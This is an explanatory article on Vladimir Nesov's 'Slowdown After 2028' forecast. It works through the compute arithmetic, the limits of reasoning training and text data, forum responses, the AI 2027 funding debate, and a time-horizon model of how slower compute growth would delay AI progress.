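# Vladimir Nesov's "Slowdown After 2028" argument about compute growth and AGI timelines

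## The argument and the compute arithmetic behind it

Since 2022, AI companies have trained each generation of leading models with far more computing power than the last. Chips get cheaper every year, but most of the growth has come from budgets, which have more than doubled annually. *Slowdown After 2028*, which Vladimir Nesov posted on the discussion forum LessWrong on 1 May 2025, examines what happens when budgets stop growing this fast. Nesov, who writes about decision theory and AI hardware, estimated that training compute would then grow three to four times more slowly. If artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work humans can) had not arrived by about 2030, it might then take decades.

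That forecast depends on three conditions. First, AI must fall short of a transformative commercial success by about 2029, because such a success would pay for still larger systems. Second, reasoning training, a later stage that trains models on tasks with checkable answers, must fail to create new abilities that are general enough. Third, pretraining on the compute of about 2030 must fail to reach what Nesov calls "crucial capability thresholds", even with the easy gains from scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. Natural text would also run out around then, so later increases in compute would improve models less. The post doesn't define the thresholds, and they need not coincide with AGI, since the forecast would also fail if an AI could take over AI research.

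In the comments under *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov did not particularly expect this hypothetical to come true but could not confidently rule it out.

### Why slower compute growth means slower progress

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. One operation is a FLOP, and hardware speed is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second. The notation 2e25 means a 2 followed by 25 zeros. Most of Nesov's calculation concerns pretraining, the first and largest training stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It also concerns training systems, the chips and datacenter that one company can use together to train one model.

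More compute makes a model better at prediction, but the returns are roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in compute improves prediction by about the same amount. Nesov writes that the advantage of a $150 billion training system over a $150 million one is only twice its advantage over a $5 billion one. The first pair differs in cost by a factor of 1,000 and the second by a factor of 30, and 1,000 is about 30 times 30.

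If compute multiplies by the same factor every year, models improve by about the same amount every year. If the factor shrinks, the yearly improvement shrinks too, but models still improve as long as compute keeps multiplying. Nesov later gave the example that if progress were three times slower, the improvement of the previous two and a half years would take about eight years.

Researchers have measured the logarithmic pattern for prediction error, but how a drop in prediction error translates into useful work is much less clear. Nesov offers the picture of steady yearly steps as a qualitative one. Some abilities may also matter only once they pass a threshold, in which case slower growth in compute lowers the chance of crossing it in any given year.

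Nesov had made the point in the same terms in a short note before the May post. He predicted that the scaling of pretraining would slow about threefold in 2027–2029. He calculated that every two years, cost grew sixfold and compute fourteenfold, which implied a $150 billion system in 2028 and a $900 billion one in 2030. Without increased spending, compute would grow only through cheaper hardware, which provides about 2.2 times the compute per dollar every two years.

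A commenter made a similar argument under Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (2025), which predicts that no known way of improving language models will lead to AGI. The commenter argued that, barring an intelligence explosion, scaling through rising budgets would end around 2030, so transformative advances are more likely before 2030 than after, to the extent that they depend on scaling. Even much greater commercial success would not move the date far, the commenter wrote, giving a range of 2028 to 2034, because each further year of growth takes exponentially more money. Nesov's forum comments of April 2025 put the funding limit at about $200 billion for a single training system, to be reached in 2027–2029.

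### From chips to growth rates

The May post starts from three generations of Nvidia chips and projects a fourth system from them.

| Year | Training system | Chips | Speed (FLOP/s) | Pretraining run (FLOP) | Cost to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 24,000 A100 | 7.2e18 | 2e25 | – |
| 2024 | Grok 3 (xAI), GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 100,000 H100 | 1e20 | 3e26 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell | 1.1e21 | 4e27 | $22–28 billion |
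| 2028 | Projection | – | 1.5e22 | 5e28 | $140 billion |

Each speed is the number of chips times the speed of one chip, which is 0.3e15 FLOP/s for an A100, 1e15 for an H100 and 2.5e15 for a Blackwell. These figures are for BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. Companies that train in a coarser 8-bit format can get about twice as many operations per second from the same chips.

Nesov converts speed into the size of a training run by assuming that training lasts 3.5 months and uses 40% of the theoretical speed. Three and a half months is about 9.2 million seconds, so a run is equivalent to 3.7 million seconds at full speed. At Abilene's 1.1e21 FLOP/s, that gives 4e27 FLOP. The 2024 systems get 3.7e26, which Nesov puts at about 3e26. For GPT-4 the same assumptions would give 2.6e25, somewhat above the 2e25 in the table. The rounding doesn't affect the growth rates, because Nesov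 derives those from the speeds.

Speed rises about 160-fold in the four years from GPT-4's system to Abilene. The fourth root of 160 is 3.55, so compute grows by a factor of 3.55 a year.

Costs rise more slowly. Abilene's 400,000–500,000 chips come in racks of 72, so they fill roughly 5,600 to 6,900 racks. At about $4 million a rack, they cost $22–28 billion, compared with $4–5 billion two years earlier. That is a 5.5-fold rise, or 2.35 times a year. At that pace, the cost would reach $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov calls "still borderline plausible", and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thinks the 2030 figure "probably can't actually happen" unless AI has crossed enough capability thresholds by then.

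These are the costs of building a system, and they are much larger than the cost of training one model on it. Nesov explained in April that a site with 100,000 H100s costs about $5 billion, while a 3e26 FLOP run occupies it for about three months, and that time is worth only about $500 million. The company can use the site for other things the rest of the time, but it needs the whole site during the run. In practice, that means building the site, so the company still has to raise the $5 billion.

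The rest of the growth comes from price-performance, the amount of compute a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation. In 2024, hardware with a speed of 1e15 FLOP/s cost about $45,000. A Blackwell chip costs about $55,000 and is 2.5 times as fast, so the same speed costs $22,000. The price roughly halves in two years, so price-performance improves by a factor of 1.42 a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has estimated the long-run rate at 1.39.

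### What happens when budgets stop growing

If companies keep spending the same amount on each new system, compute can grow only as fast as hardware gets cheaper. Growth then falls from 3.55x a year to about 1.4x.

Nesov describes this as 3.7 times slower. Dividing 3.55 by 1.4 gives only 2.5, because the right comparison is between the times the two rates need to reach the same multiple, and those depend on logarithms:

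ln 3.55 / ln 1.4 = 1.267 / 0.336 ≈ 3.8

(The post's 3.7 comes from slightly different rounding.) Compute doubles in under seven months when it grows 3.55 times a year, and in a little over two years when it grows 1.4 times a year. Because returns on compute are roughly logarithmic, the ratio between these doubling times also applies to the pace of progress, at least the part that comes from larger training runs.

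Over the six years from 2022 to 2028 the faster rate multiplies compute by 3.55 to the sixth power, about 2,000. To gain another factor of 2,000 at the slower rate takes

ln 2,000 / ln 1.4 = 7.60 / 0.336 ≈ 22.6 years

which is where the post's date of about 2050 comes from. On these assumptions, six years of scaling take more than two decades to repeat.

### How much the inputs matter

The 3.55 figure is an average over four years in which growth was already slowing. Speed rose about 3.7 times a year between the 2022 and 2024 systems and 3.3 times a year between the 2024 and 2026 systems. Starting from 3.3, the slowdown is 3.6-fold, which barely changes the claim. The post's speed for 2028 is also slightly high for its own prices. If compute per dollar grows 1.42 times a year, $140 billion would buy about 1.3e22 FLOP/s, not the 1.5e22 in the table. Starting from the lower figure, compute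 after 2028 would reach any given level about five months later than the post projects.

Price-performance matters far more. If it improved by 1.3 times a year, the second factor of 2,000 would take 29 years; at 1.5 times a year, it would take 19. Nesov has no detailed theory of why the historical rate should hold until 2050, and said in the comments that he uses it as a concrete anchor for adjusting predictions. If hardware got cheaper more slowly than it has historically, the slowdown would be worse than the post describes.

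Nesov later corrected the cost of Abilene to $40–45 billion for the whole site, or about $105,000 per chip. The $22–28 billion covers only the computing hardware. The corrected figure adds networking between the racks and about $15 billion for buildings, power supply and cooling, which were the separate responsibility of Crusoe, the company building the site. Older datacenters could not house the new racks, which draw too much power and give off too much heat.

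The correction weakens the match with Epoch AI's trend. At $105,000 a chip, a speed of 1e15 FLOP/s costs $42,000 at Abilene, barely less than the $45,000 of 2024, which also included buildings and power. Price-performance on full costs therefore hardly improved between the two systems, and only the longer historical trend supports the 1.4 figure. Nesov answers that buildings and power lines outlast several generations of chips, so they are a large share of costs while sites keep getting bigger and a much smaller share once a company only has to replace the chips. He therefore expected about 30% less compute in 2025–2030 than the first estimate implied, a gradual recovery of the lost share in perhaps 2030–2035, and no change to the projections after that.

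Flat spending is the least realistic of the assumptions, and Nesov admitted in the comments that it oversimplifies. Even if AI got no better than it was in 2025, its use would spread and the largest AI companies would slowly grow richer. If budgets rose by 5% a year after inflation, compute would grow 1.47 times a year and the wait would drop from 22.6 years to just under 20. Training runs would probably get longer too, once there was less reason to hurry on to the next generation of chips. Doubling their length would save about two years, though only once. These changes would shorten the wait by years, but compute would still grow much more slowly than in 2022–2028.

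The $140 billion ceiling is a judgement about how much spending investors will accept. Nesov based it on the earnings of today's technology giants. A product that is mildly useful to everyone in the world brings in on the order of $100 billion a year, and a company with that income could plausibly spend $200 billion, but not $1 trillion, on new datacenters every two years. Computing hardware would account for $140 billion of the $200 billion. An AI that did a sizeable part of human work could justify more spending, since the world's wages total tens of trillions of dollars a year. Nesov was less sure of the date than of the sum. In 2025, companies were not yet talking enough about five-gigawatt sites, the size this spending would buy, for him to be confident in 2028, and he thought 2029–2031 more likely.

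However, the exact ceiling matters little. With costs rising by a factor of 2.35 each year, a limit twice as high would postpone the slowdown by only ten months. A much longer delay would require revenue to keep multiplying as well.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that, on current trends, the largest models of 2030 will require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, the range that Nesov thought probably out of reach. The report says such sums could be justified if AI can automate significant tasks in the economy, and notes that AI companies' revenues would pass hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030 if they kept tripling every year. The two views disagree less than they seem to, because Nesov's forecast concerns the case in which that revenue doesn't come.

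Lead times, as well as funding, may limit compute growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* starts with OpenAI's stock of computing hardware, which is worth over $15 billion and growing about 2.2 times a year, close to Nesov's 2.35 for the cost of single systems. If that trend continued, it would produce a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. But bigger projects take longer to plan and build, and investors want to see returns from one before they pay for the next. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between the start of a project and the finished product, which delays the trillion-dollar cluster to around 2035. Growth would then slow gradually over several years, rather than abruptly in 2028 as in the simple version of Nesov's argument.

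## Reasoning training and text data: the two supporting claims and later evidence

Slower growth in compute would matter less if AI companies had another way to keep improving their models. In 2025 the obvious candidate was reasoning training.

### How reasoning training works

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR): training on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with a known result or code that has to pass tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek made a working recipe public in its report on the model DeepSeek-R1. Training starts from a base model, which has only gone through pretraining. For each problem the model writes a group of attempted solutions, and the checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The algorithm then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

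advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Finally, it adjusts the model's parameters so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6.

If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model then learns nothing from the problem. RLVR can only reinforce solutions that the model already finds sometimes. The model could still gain new abilities, because improving on easier problems may let it occasionally solve harder ones. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, acquired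 its abilities through reinforcement learning, and Nesov thought RLVR might start to create abilities too if companies used much more compute for it.

### The evidence for elicitation

Nesov suspected, though, that RLVR was mostly elicitation, making a model reliably use abilities it already has. If so, the base model limits what RLVR can achieve, and slower progress in pretraining would also slow reasoning models. In spring 2025 there was no public evidence that RLVR kept helping beyond a modest amount of training, or that its benefits extended far beyond competition maths and coding. OpenAI's o1 and o3 probably had different base models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1), so some of the improvement from o1 to o3 may have come from the change of base model.

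One piece of evidence was the s1 paper, in which Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained ordinary instruction-following models to imitate 1,000 worked examples of reasoning and got results comparable to those of models trained with RLVR. A thousand examples are too few to teach a model much mathematics, so most of the knowledge was presumably in the models already.

Yang Yue and colleagues tested the limit more directly in 2025 by measuring pass@k, the share of tasks for which at least one of k attempts is correct, before and after RLVR. The trained models did better when k was small, but the base models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the benchmark.

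An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems on a single attempt. RLVR raises the chance to 80% on half of the problems but lowers it to zero on the other half, because the model no longer tries the approach those problems need. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 5 problems on average and the trained model solves 40. With 14 attempts, the averages are about 51 for the base model (1 − 0.95^14 is 0.51) and 50 for the trained model. With 100 attempts, they are about 99 and 50.

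In the experiments of Yue and colleagues, the crossover hardly moved when they changed the details of the algorithm or trained for 450 steps instead of 150. If anything, it moved to fewer attempts. This worried Nesov because a crossover that never moves to more attempts would cap the trained model's score. For example, a short RLVR run might cross the base model at 100 attempts, where both solve 70% of the tasks. If longer runs always cross at 100 attempts or fewer, the trained model never solves more than 70% with 100 attempts, and it can't do better with one. On many important tasks base models are not very reliable even with 400 attempts, and Nesov wrote that a bound of this kind would be "crippling" for RLVR. But 450 steps is a short run from which to infer a permanent ceiling, and he claimed only that there might be one.

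A commenter objected that models trained to prove theorems keep improving at very large k. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solves 86.6% of the problems in MiniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics, with 1,024 attempts and 88.9% with 8,192. Nesov replied that these figures can't show whether there is a crossover without the base model's own curve. The comparison would need a base model that can already write in Lean, the proof-checking language, followed by training that is almost all RLVR, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2's training seemed more complicated than that. Both models would also have to write at similar length, because otherwise the trained one might do better just by thinking longer.

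### Later tests of the limit

Experiments from 2026 suggest that the crossover is common but not universal. Cai and colleagues trained five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on three sets of maths problems. After ordinary RLVR, the average pass@256 was half a percentage point lower than for the base models. Some individual results changed much more, in both directions. A Llama model fell from 73.6% to 55.4% on MATH500, while Qwen3-8B rose from 12.2% to 36.7% on AIME 2025, an American school competition.

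The same team then tried to raise the limit. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 attempts per problem to find problems the model rarely or never solved. A teacher model wrote solutions to 20 of these, and the model was trained on them, then with RLVR on problems of suitable difficulty. Average pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above the base models. Across the five models, 226 of the 538 failures at 256 attempts became successes, but 38 successes became failures, leaving 350 failures in total. This shows that the base model's limit can move, but the teacher's solutions contributed to the gain. A company with the world's strongest model has no stronger teacher, so it would need human experts or some way of exploiting its own model's rare successes.

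Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, and up to 1,024 attempts. They trained both models on 48,000 maths problems for 200 steps. The most common result matched that of Yue and colleagues, with training raising the score on the first attempt but lowering it at 1,024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a task that the Qwen base model rarely solved, RLVR raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training set reversed the direction of change on a coding benchmark.

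They also compared the Qwen model's approaches in 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after training. The average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Those approaches may not be new, because an approach that the base model takes 2% of the time would be missing from all 16 answers in 72% of cases. Cheng and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that RLVR can widen or narrow coverage just by changing how often a language model uses strategies it already has. So a rising pass@1024 refutes the fixed ceiling but doesn't show that RLVR creates new strategies.

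For Nesov's argument, the new abilities would also have to be general, and the results on this are less encouraging. Training on maths reliably improved maths, but it improved performance on some other tasks and worsened it on others. On many tasks, the same training had opposite effects on the Qwen and Gemma models.

### How far more reinforcement learning helps

In May 2025 Nesov wanted to see a scaling law for RLVR, a measured relationship between compute and ability like the one for pretraining. He has since changed his mind about RLVR, but at the time he expected the question to be mostly settled by 2028. A first law arrived within six months. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters, and found that the pass rate on held-out maths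 problems follows an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute that gives half of the possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. With B at 2, close to the measured value for the best recipe, doubling the compute from C_mid gives 80% of the gain and a tenfold increase gives 99%. In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the result at 100,000.

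For a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, RLVR saturates, roughly as Nesov feared, though the ceiling depends on choices that have nothing to do with pretraining. With one early recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer reasoning also raised it, as did using a larger model. A mixture-of-experts version of Llama 4 overtook the small model's performance with a sixth of the compute and had a much higher ceiling. This fits the idea that a better base model lets reinforcement learning achieve more. The law doesn't cover what happens when a company keeps adding new kinds of tasks, which may be the more important case for Nesov's question.

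Cheng and colleagues compared the S-curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, fitting both to the first 200 training steps and extending them to step 350. The model trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on maths and code flattened as the S-curve predicted. Predictions were less reliable for coding and planning tasks than for maths.

RLVR could also become too expensive to scale up while it is still improving models. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts that raising a model's score on AIME problems from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, but only 100 times as much inference, the computation a model uses when it answers. Using a rougher conversion from inference to training, Ord concluded that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need about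 a million times as much reinforcement learning.

Companies could increase reinforcement learning by such multiples once because they started from very little. Even DeepSeek-R1-Zero, according to Khatri and colleagues, used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. An xAI chart from July 2025 suggests that Grok 4 used about equal amounts for each. At that ratio, a further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the whole training run use 5.5 times as much compute. By this reckoning, companies can't repeat the gains of 2024 and 2025, which added little to total training compute.

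The million-fold figure is the weakest of these numbers. Under the LessWrong copy of *How Well Does RL Scale?*, one commenter pointed out that if reinforcement learning only extracts less information per operation, its curve shifts without becoming flatter. He guessed that reinforcement learning needs 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude of compute as pretraining, while Ord's figures imply 3 times as many. A GPT-sized jump would then take 1,000 to 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Ord agreed that low information efficiency couldn't explain the whole effect.

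Another commenter there argued that Ord had missed the purpose of RLVR, which is to reach levels of performance that an untrained model would never reach however long it thought. Ord answered that most of the benefit comes from making long reasoning productive, so companies pay for that reasoning every time someone uses the model. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* disputes this for 2025, saying that most of that year's improvement probably did not come from unlocking better inference scaling. It makes an exception for some of the advances behind gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

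On the EA Forum, a commenter called Sharmake argued, much like Nesov, that reinforcement learning mostly elicits abilities a model already gained in pretraining, and that the returns on pretraining haven't declined much. Ord thinks the returns on both have weakened. The discussion also quotes Nesov on GPT-4.5, a large model that disappointed many people. Nesov argued that GPT-4.5 had only about three times the compute of some models people compared it with, so its performance is little evidence about systems with 120 to 250 times its compute. Ord replied that OpenAI had shelved the model almost immediately, which suggests that the company was disappointed too. If Ord is right about weakening returns, progress from compute would slow before 2028, while budgets are still growing.

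Both sides made their arguments before AI systems solved long-standing open problems in mathematics in 2026. Whatever the process is called, these systems can do things that nobody could do before. The proofs don't show how much RLVR contributed, since pretraining, long reasoning and large numbers of attempts may also have helped. A limit on elicitation would also matter least in mathematics, because a computer can check a formal proof. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts is still useful there, whereas in most other work it is hard to pick out the one good attempt.

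### The data wall

Nesov's other supporting claim is that the data wall, the point at which larger training runs need more natural text than exists, will come sooner than older estimates implied. He attributes this to mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). These models give better results for the same compute but need more text.

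A January 2025 paper that Nesov cites measured how much more data sparse models need in compute-optimal training, which splits a fixed amount of compute between model size and data to minimize prediction error. A model that uses one in 8 of its parameters for each token needs about 3 times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, which uses all of them. At one in 32, it needs about 6 times as many. Intuitively, each token trains only a small part of the network, so it takes more tokens to train the rest.

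For dense models, the ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter in DeepMind's Chinchilla study and 40 in Meta's later and larger Llama 3 work. Taking 40 as the starting point gives 120 for the 1:8 model and 240 for the 1:32 model. The number of tokens then follows from a standard approximation, by which training takes six operations per active parameter per token. With N active parameters, D tokens and r tokens per parameter:

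C = 6ND and N = D/r, so C = 6D²/r and D = √(rC/6)

With r = 240 and 4e27 FLOP, Nesov's figure for 2026, D is the square root of 1.6e29, or 400 trillion tokens. The other cases work the same way:

| Model | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens at 4e27 FLOP (2026) | Tokens at 5e28 FLOP (2028) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 40 | 160 trillion | 580 trillion |
| MoE, 1:8 | 120 | 280 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
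| MoE, 1:32 | 240 | 400 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

Actual datasets are much smaller. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, held an estimated 240 trillion tokens before 2023, with no quality filtering.

Companies can train on the same text several times. According to a May 2023 paper, about five repetitions are nearly as good as five times as much new text, and up to 15 still help somewhat. Five passes over 40 trillion tokens make 200 trillion, which is enough for a 1:32 model at 1e27 FLOP. Fifteen passes would be enough for 9e27 FLOP. The 2028 model would need 14 passes over 100 trillion tokens, and Nesov doubted that this would work well. The data limit is gradual because a company can also choose a less sparse model or train a larger one on less text than is ideal, though either choice gives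 up some of the improvement expected from the extra compute.

Commenters doubted that even five repetitions would work at this scale, because the 2023 experiments used datasets of less than a trillion tokens. A dataset 40 times as large already repeats the same ideas in different words. It may contain 20 explanations of the Schrödinger equation, and the last ten probably teach a model little about physics. One commenter suggested that a dataset of 10 trillion tokens might be repeated only once before returns diminish.

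Nesov answered that ordinary scaling laws already include this kind of redundancy, and that new text, however unoriginal, keeps improving prediction at the usual slow logarithmic rate. He also noted that poor new text can do more harm than repeating good text. In the 2023 paper, training twice on the half of a dataset most similar to Wikipedia gave better results than training once on the whole dataset. Nesov therefore proposed repeating the best material more often than the rest. This evidence doesn't establish how many times a company can usefully repeat 40 trillion tokens.

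The quality of the remaining text may matter more than its quantity. Ord gives the example of a model trained on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes. Its prediction error would keep falling with every tenfold increase in rhymes, but it wouldn't become more useful. Ord thinks GPT-4-level models have already learned from most books and that more Reddit comments won't add much.

Nesov expected companies to put some of the surplus compute into video. One commenter, drawing on arguments by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, replied that current pretraining works well only for text, because a video frame has far more possible values than a token and is much harder to predict.

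Synthetic text, which models write themselves, would undermine both of Nesov's supporting claims if it worked. A commenter under *Slowdown After 2028* suggested using a model improved by RLVR to write training data for a new base model. Even if RLVR only raises a model's single-attempt score towards what its base model could do in 100 attempts, a new base model that is as good on one attempt as its predecessor was after RLVR should be better still with 100, and RLVR can then raise its single-attempt score again. The commenter thought this plausible in mathematics and coding, where a program can discard mistakes, but warned that the gains might level off after a few rounds. In other sciences, the AI would have to run experiments to find out which of its answers were right.

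## Responses in 2025 and the comparison with AI 2027

Most early commenters on Nesov's post accepted that compute growth would slow around the end of the decade, but disagreed about how much it would slow and how soon anyone would notice.

One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* argued that AI progress trails compute by a few years. A company needs time to learn to use a much bigger training system and to find data for it. Its researchers also keep finding better algorithms for a while after their computing power stops growing. If compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, the commenter expected progress to become obviously slower only around 2031 or 2032. This lag would delay the slowdown without making it milder, so fast progress in 2030 wouldn't refute Nesov's argument.

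Another commenter started from chip factories instead of budgets. On this view, the compute of a training run depends on the speed of a given area of chip, the area of AI chips the world produces, the share of them that one run uses, and the length of the run. For the next three years the commenter expected the first three to grow by factors of 1.35, 1.65 and 1.5 a year, which multiply to about 3.3, close to Nesov's 3.55. But AI was then using only 5–10% of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the chips. Once it has used up the spare capacity, production can grow only as fast as new factories open, and one run's share of the world's chips can't rise forever. For the longer run the commenter guessed 1.3 for production and 1.2 for chip efficiency, or 1.56 together:

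ln 3.55 / ln 1.56 = 1.267 / 0.445 ≈ 2.8

That is a 2.8-fold slowdown instead of a 3.7-fold one. Nesov thought world chip production was a poor guide to what a single company could afford, but he reached nearly the same number from the history of the dot-com boom. The largest projects of that time cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars. Twenty-five years later, the largest technology companies could spend about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. If the leading AI company of 2050 spends three times $140 billion a year and puts two years' spending into one training system, the system costs $840 billion. Spending six times as much increases compute by about as much as five years of falling hardware prices, so Nesov accepted 2045 in place of 2050 for the second 2,000-fold increase. He also thought a slowdown would bankrupt many AI companies in the early 2030s, after which spending would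 grow again from a lower level.

Several commenters pointed to Nvidia's profit margins, which competition might remove. Nesov calculated that avoidable margins made up at most 60% of the cost of a training system, so removing them would save about 2.8 years out of 22.5. The gain comes only once, and if it comes before 2029, it sharpens the contrast with the 2030s. In a later comment, he put Nvidia's margin at only about 25% of a datacenter's cost, which would save ten months.

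The lower figure also weakens a defence of Nesov's own growth rate. One commenter had derived the rate of 1.4 a year by combining 1.25-fold annual growth in computation per unit of chip area, a 5% annual fall in manufacturing costs, and a one-time fourfold gain from shrinking margins, spread over two decades. With margins at 25% of costs, the one-time gain is only 1.33-fold, and the growth rate falls to about 1.33 a year. At that rate, the second factor of 2,000 takes nearly 27 years.

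Another commenter argued that hardware progress might slow even more, because chips have improved through ever-higher research spending, and flat sales of AI chips would mean flat research budgets. Nesov replied that advances in chipmaking take many years, so investment from 2022–2030 had yet to show its full effect and might sustain the trend through the 2030s. That is a reason to doubt an immediate stall, but not much reason to expect the trend to continue in the 2040s.

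### AI 2027 and the funding cliff

A month before Nesov's post, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates coding in 2027 and becomes generally superintelligent in 2028. Nesov's post doesn't discuss the scenario, but he joined a long exchange about its finances under Randaly's *Comments on "AI 2027"* (2025).

The year in AI 2027's title was roughly its authors' most likely one, and most of them didn't treat it as their median. Co-author Eli Lifland said each of them gave at least a 20% chance to "superhuman coders" by 2027. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median was early 2028. A superhuman coder is a stricter standard than an AI that codes well. It has to match a company that has 30 copies of each programmer, all as good as its best one and working 30 times faster.

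Randaly objected to the assumption in the scenario's timelines model that, after 2028, compute would keep growing by a factor of 2.35 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 1.5, half the earlier factors of 4.7 and 3. On Nesov's logarithmic measure, halving the compute factor is a 1.8-fold slowdown (ln 4.7 / ln 2.35), much milder than Nesov's own 3.7-fold slowdown. It is milder because the model's figures imply, by Randaly's calculation, that research budgets still grow by a factor of 1.7 a year after 2028.

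Randaly expected them to collapse instead. OpenAI spent about $4 billion on research and development in 2024. If that grew 2.6 times a year, it would reach $70 billion in 2027 and $183 billion in 2028, which is more than venture capitalists worldwide invested in business software in 2024. Revenue wouldn't cover it either, since by Randaly's estimate serving customers took 75% of OpenAI's revenue and a revenue-sharing agreement with Microsoft took another 20%. So if superhuman coding needed even one more year of growth than the money allowed, AGI might slip from 2028 to the mid-2030s or later.

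Lifland answered that the halving was a quick guess and that changing it would hardly affect the median. This is limited reassurance, because with his median settings, one version of the model had superhuman coders arriving before the slowdown would start, in January 2027 or September 2028, depending on the assumed shape of the trend. Lifland agreed that the forecast should have a long tail, and his own 90th percentile was after 2050. But he was very sceptical of such a steep drop, since AI that came close to AGI in 2027 would bring in more revenue and keep investors interested. Randaly replied that investors want profits, and that approaching AGI at a loss wouldn't persuade them.

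Nesov argued that AI companies could survive a slowdown by cutting research. They were losing money mainly on compute for experiments, and that spending matters most while models are improving quickly. If no company can raise money for research, none falls behind by cutting it. Randaly pointed out that this would still falsify AI 2027's spending forecast, and that OpenAI might not break even with no research at all, since overheads could take the remaining 5% of revenue. Nesov thought the 75% figure was too uncertain to support the argument, because better training can halve the cost of running a model. Randaly conceded the point but still expected OpenAI to go bankrupt, because it would have to change course before it had enough evidence that progress was slowing.

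They also disagreed about how a crash would affect the price of compute. Nesov noted that running a datacenter over its lifetime adds only 10–20% to the cost of building it. Owners would therefore keep renting out chips even if prices fell to 20–30% of what they needed to recover their investment, and surviving AI companies would get cheap compute. Randaly answered that the owners would still be ruined, nobody would order new chips, and progress in chipmaking would stop. Both could be right, since a glut of chips could last a few years and be followed by a shortage of better hardware in the decades when Nesov's calculation depends on it.

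Neither side could determine from finances alone whether AI would be speeding up its own development by the time funding ran short. One forum commenter observed in spring 2025 that this happens in AI 2027 only because reinforcement learning takes off promptly.

### From compute to capability

Nesov described the effect of slower compute growth only qualitatively. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives a formula for it. The paper measures AI ability by time horizon, a metric from the evaluation group METR. An AI agent's time horizon is how long a human would take to do the software tasks that the agent completes with 50% reliability. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

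The model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is a multiplier for better algorithms. In the second equation, which describes research, E is the compute used for experiments, λ sets how much running more experiments helps, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can hold steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so algorithms end up improving at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experiments keep constant shares of total compute, which grows at rate g, then

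growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

where γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute. Both the time horizon and compute grew at steady rates in 2019–2025, so γ must have been constant over that period. If it stays constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. A 3.7-fold slowdown like Nesov's would stretch the doubling time from seven months to about 26.

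Whitfill and colleagues checked the constant γ on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. The time horizon rose roughly in line with compute on a logarithmic scale, though it levelled off somewhat at the highest levels of compute. Two families are limited evidence for a law, and Whitfill and colleagues don't regard the result as decisive.

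The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI then reaches one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because less of the progress towards them happens before the slowdown. If the levelling-off is real, the delays grow, and one-week tasks at 50% reliability arrive seven years late instead of two.

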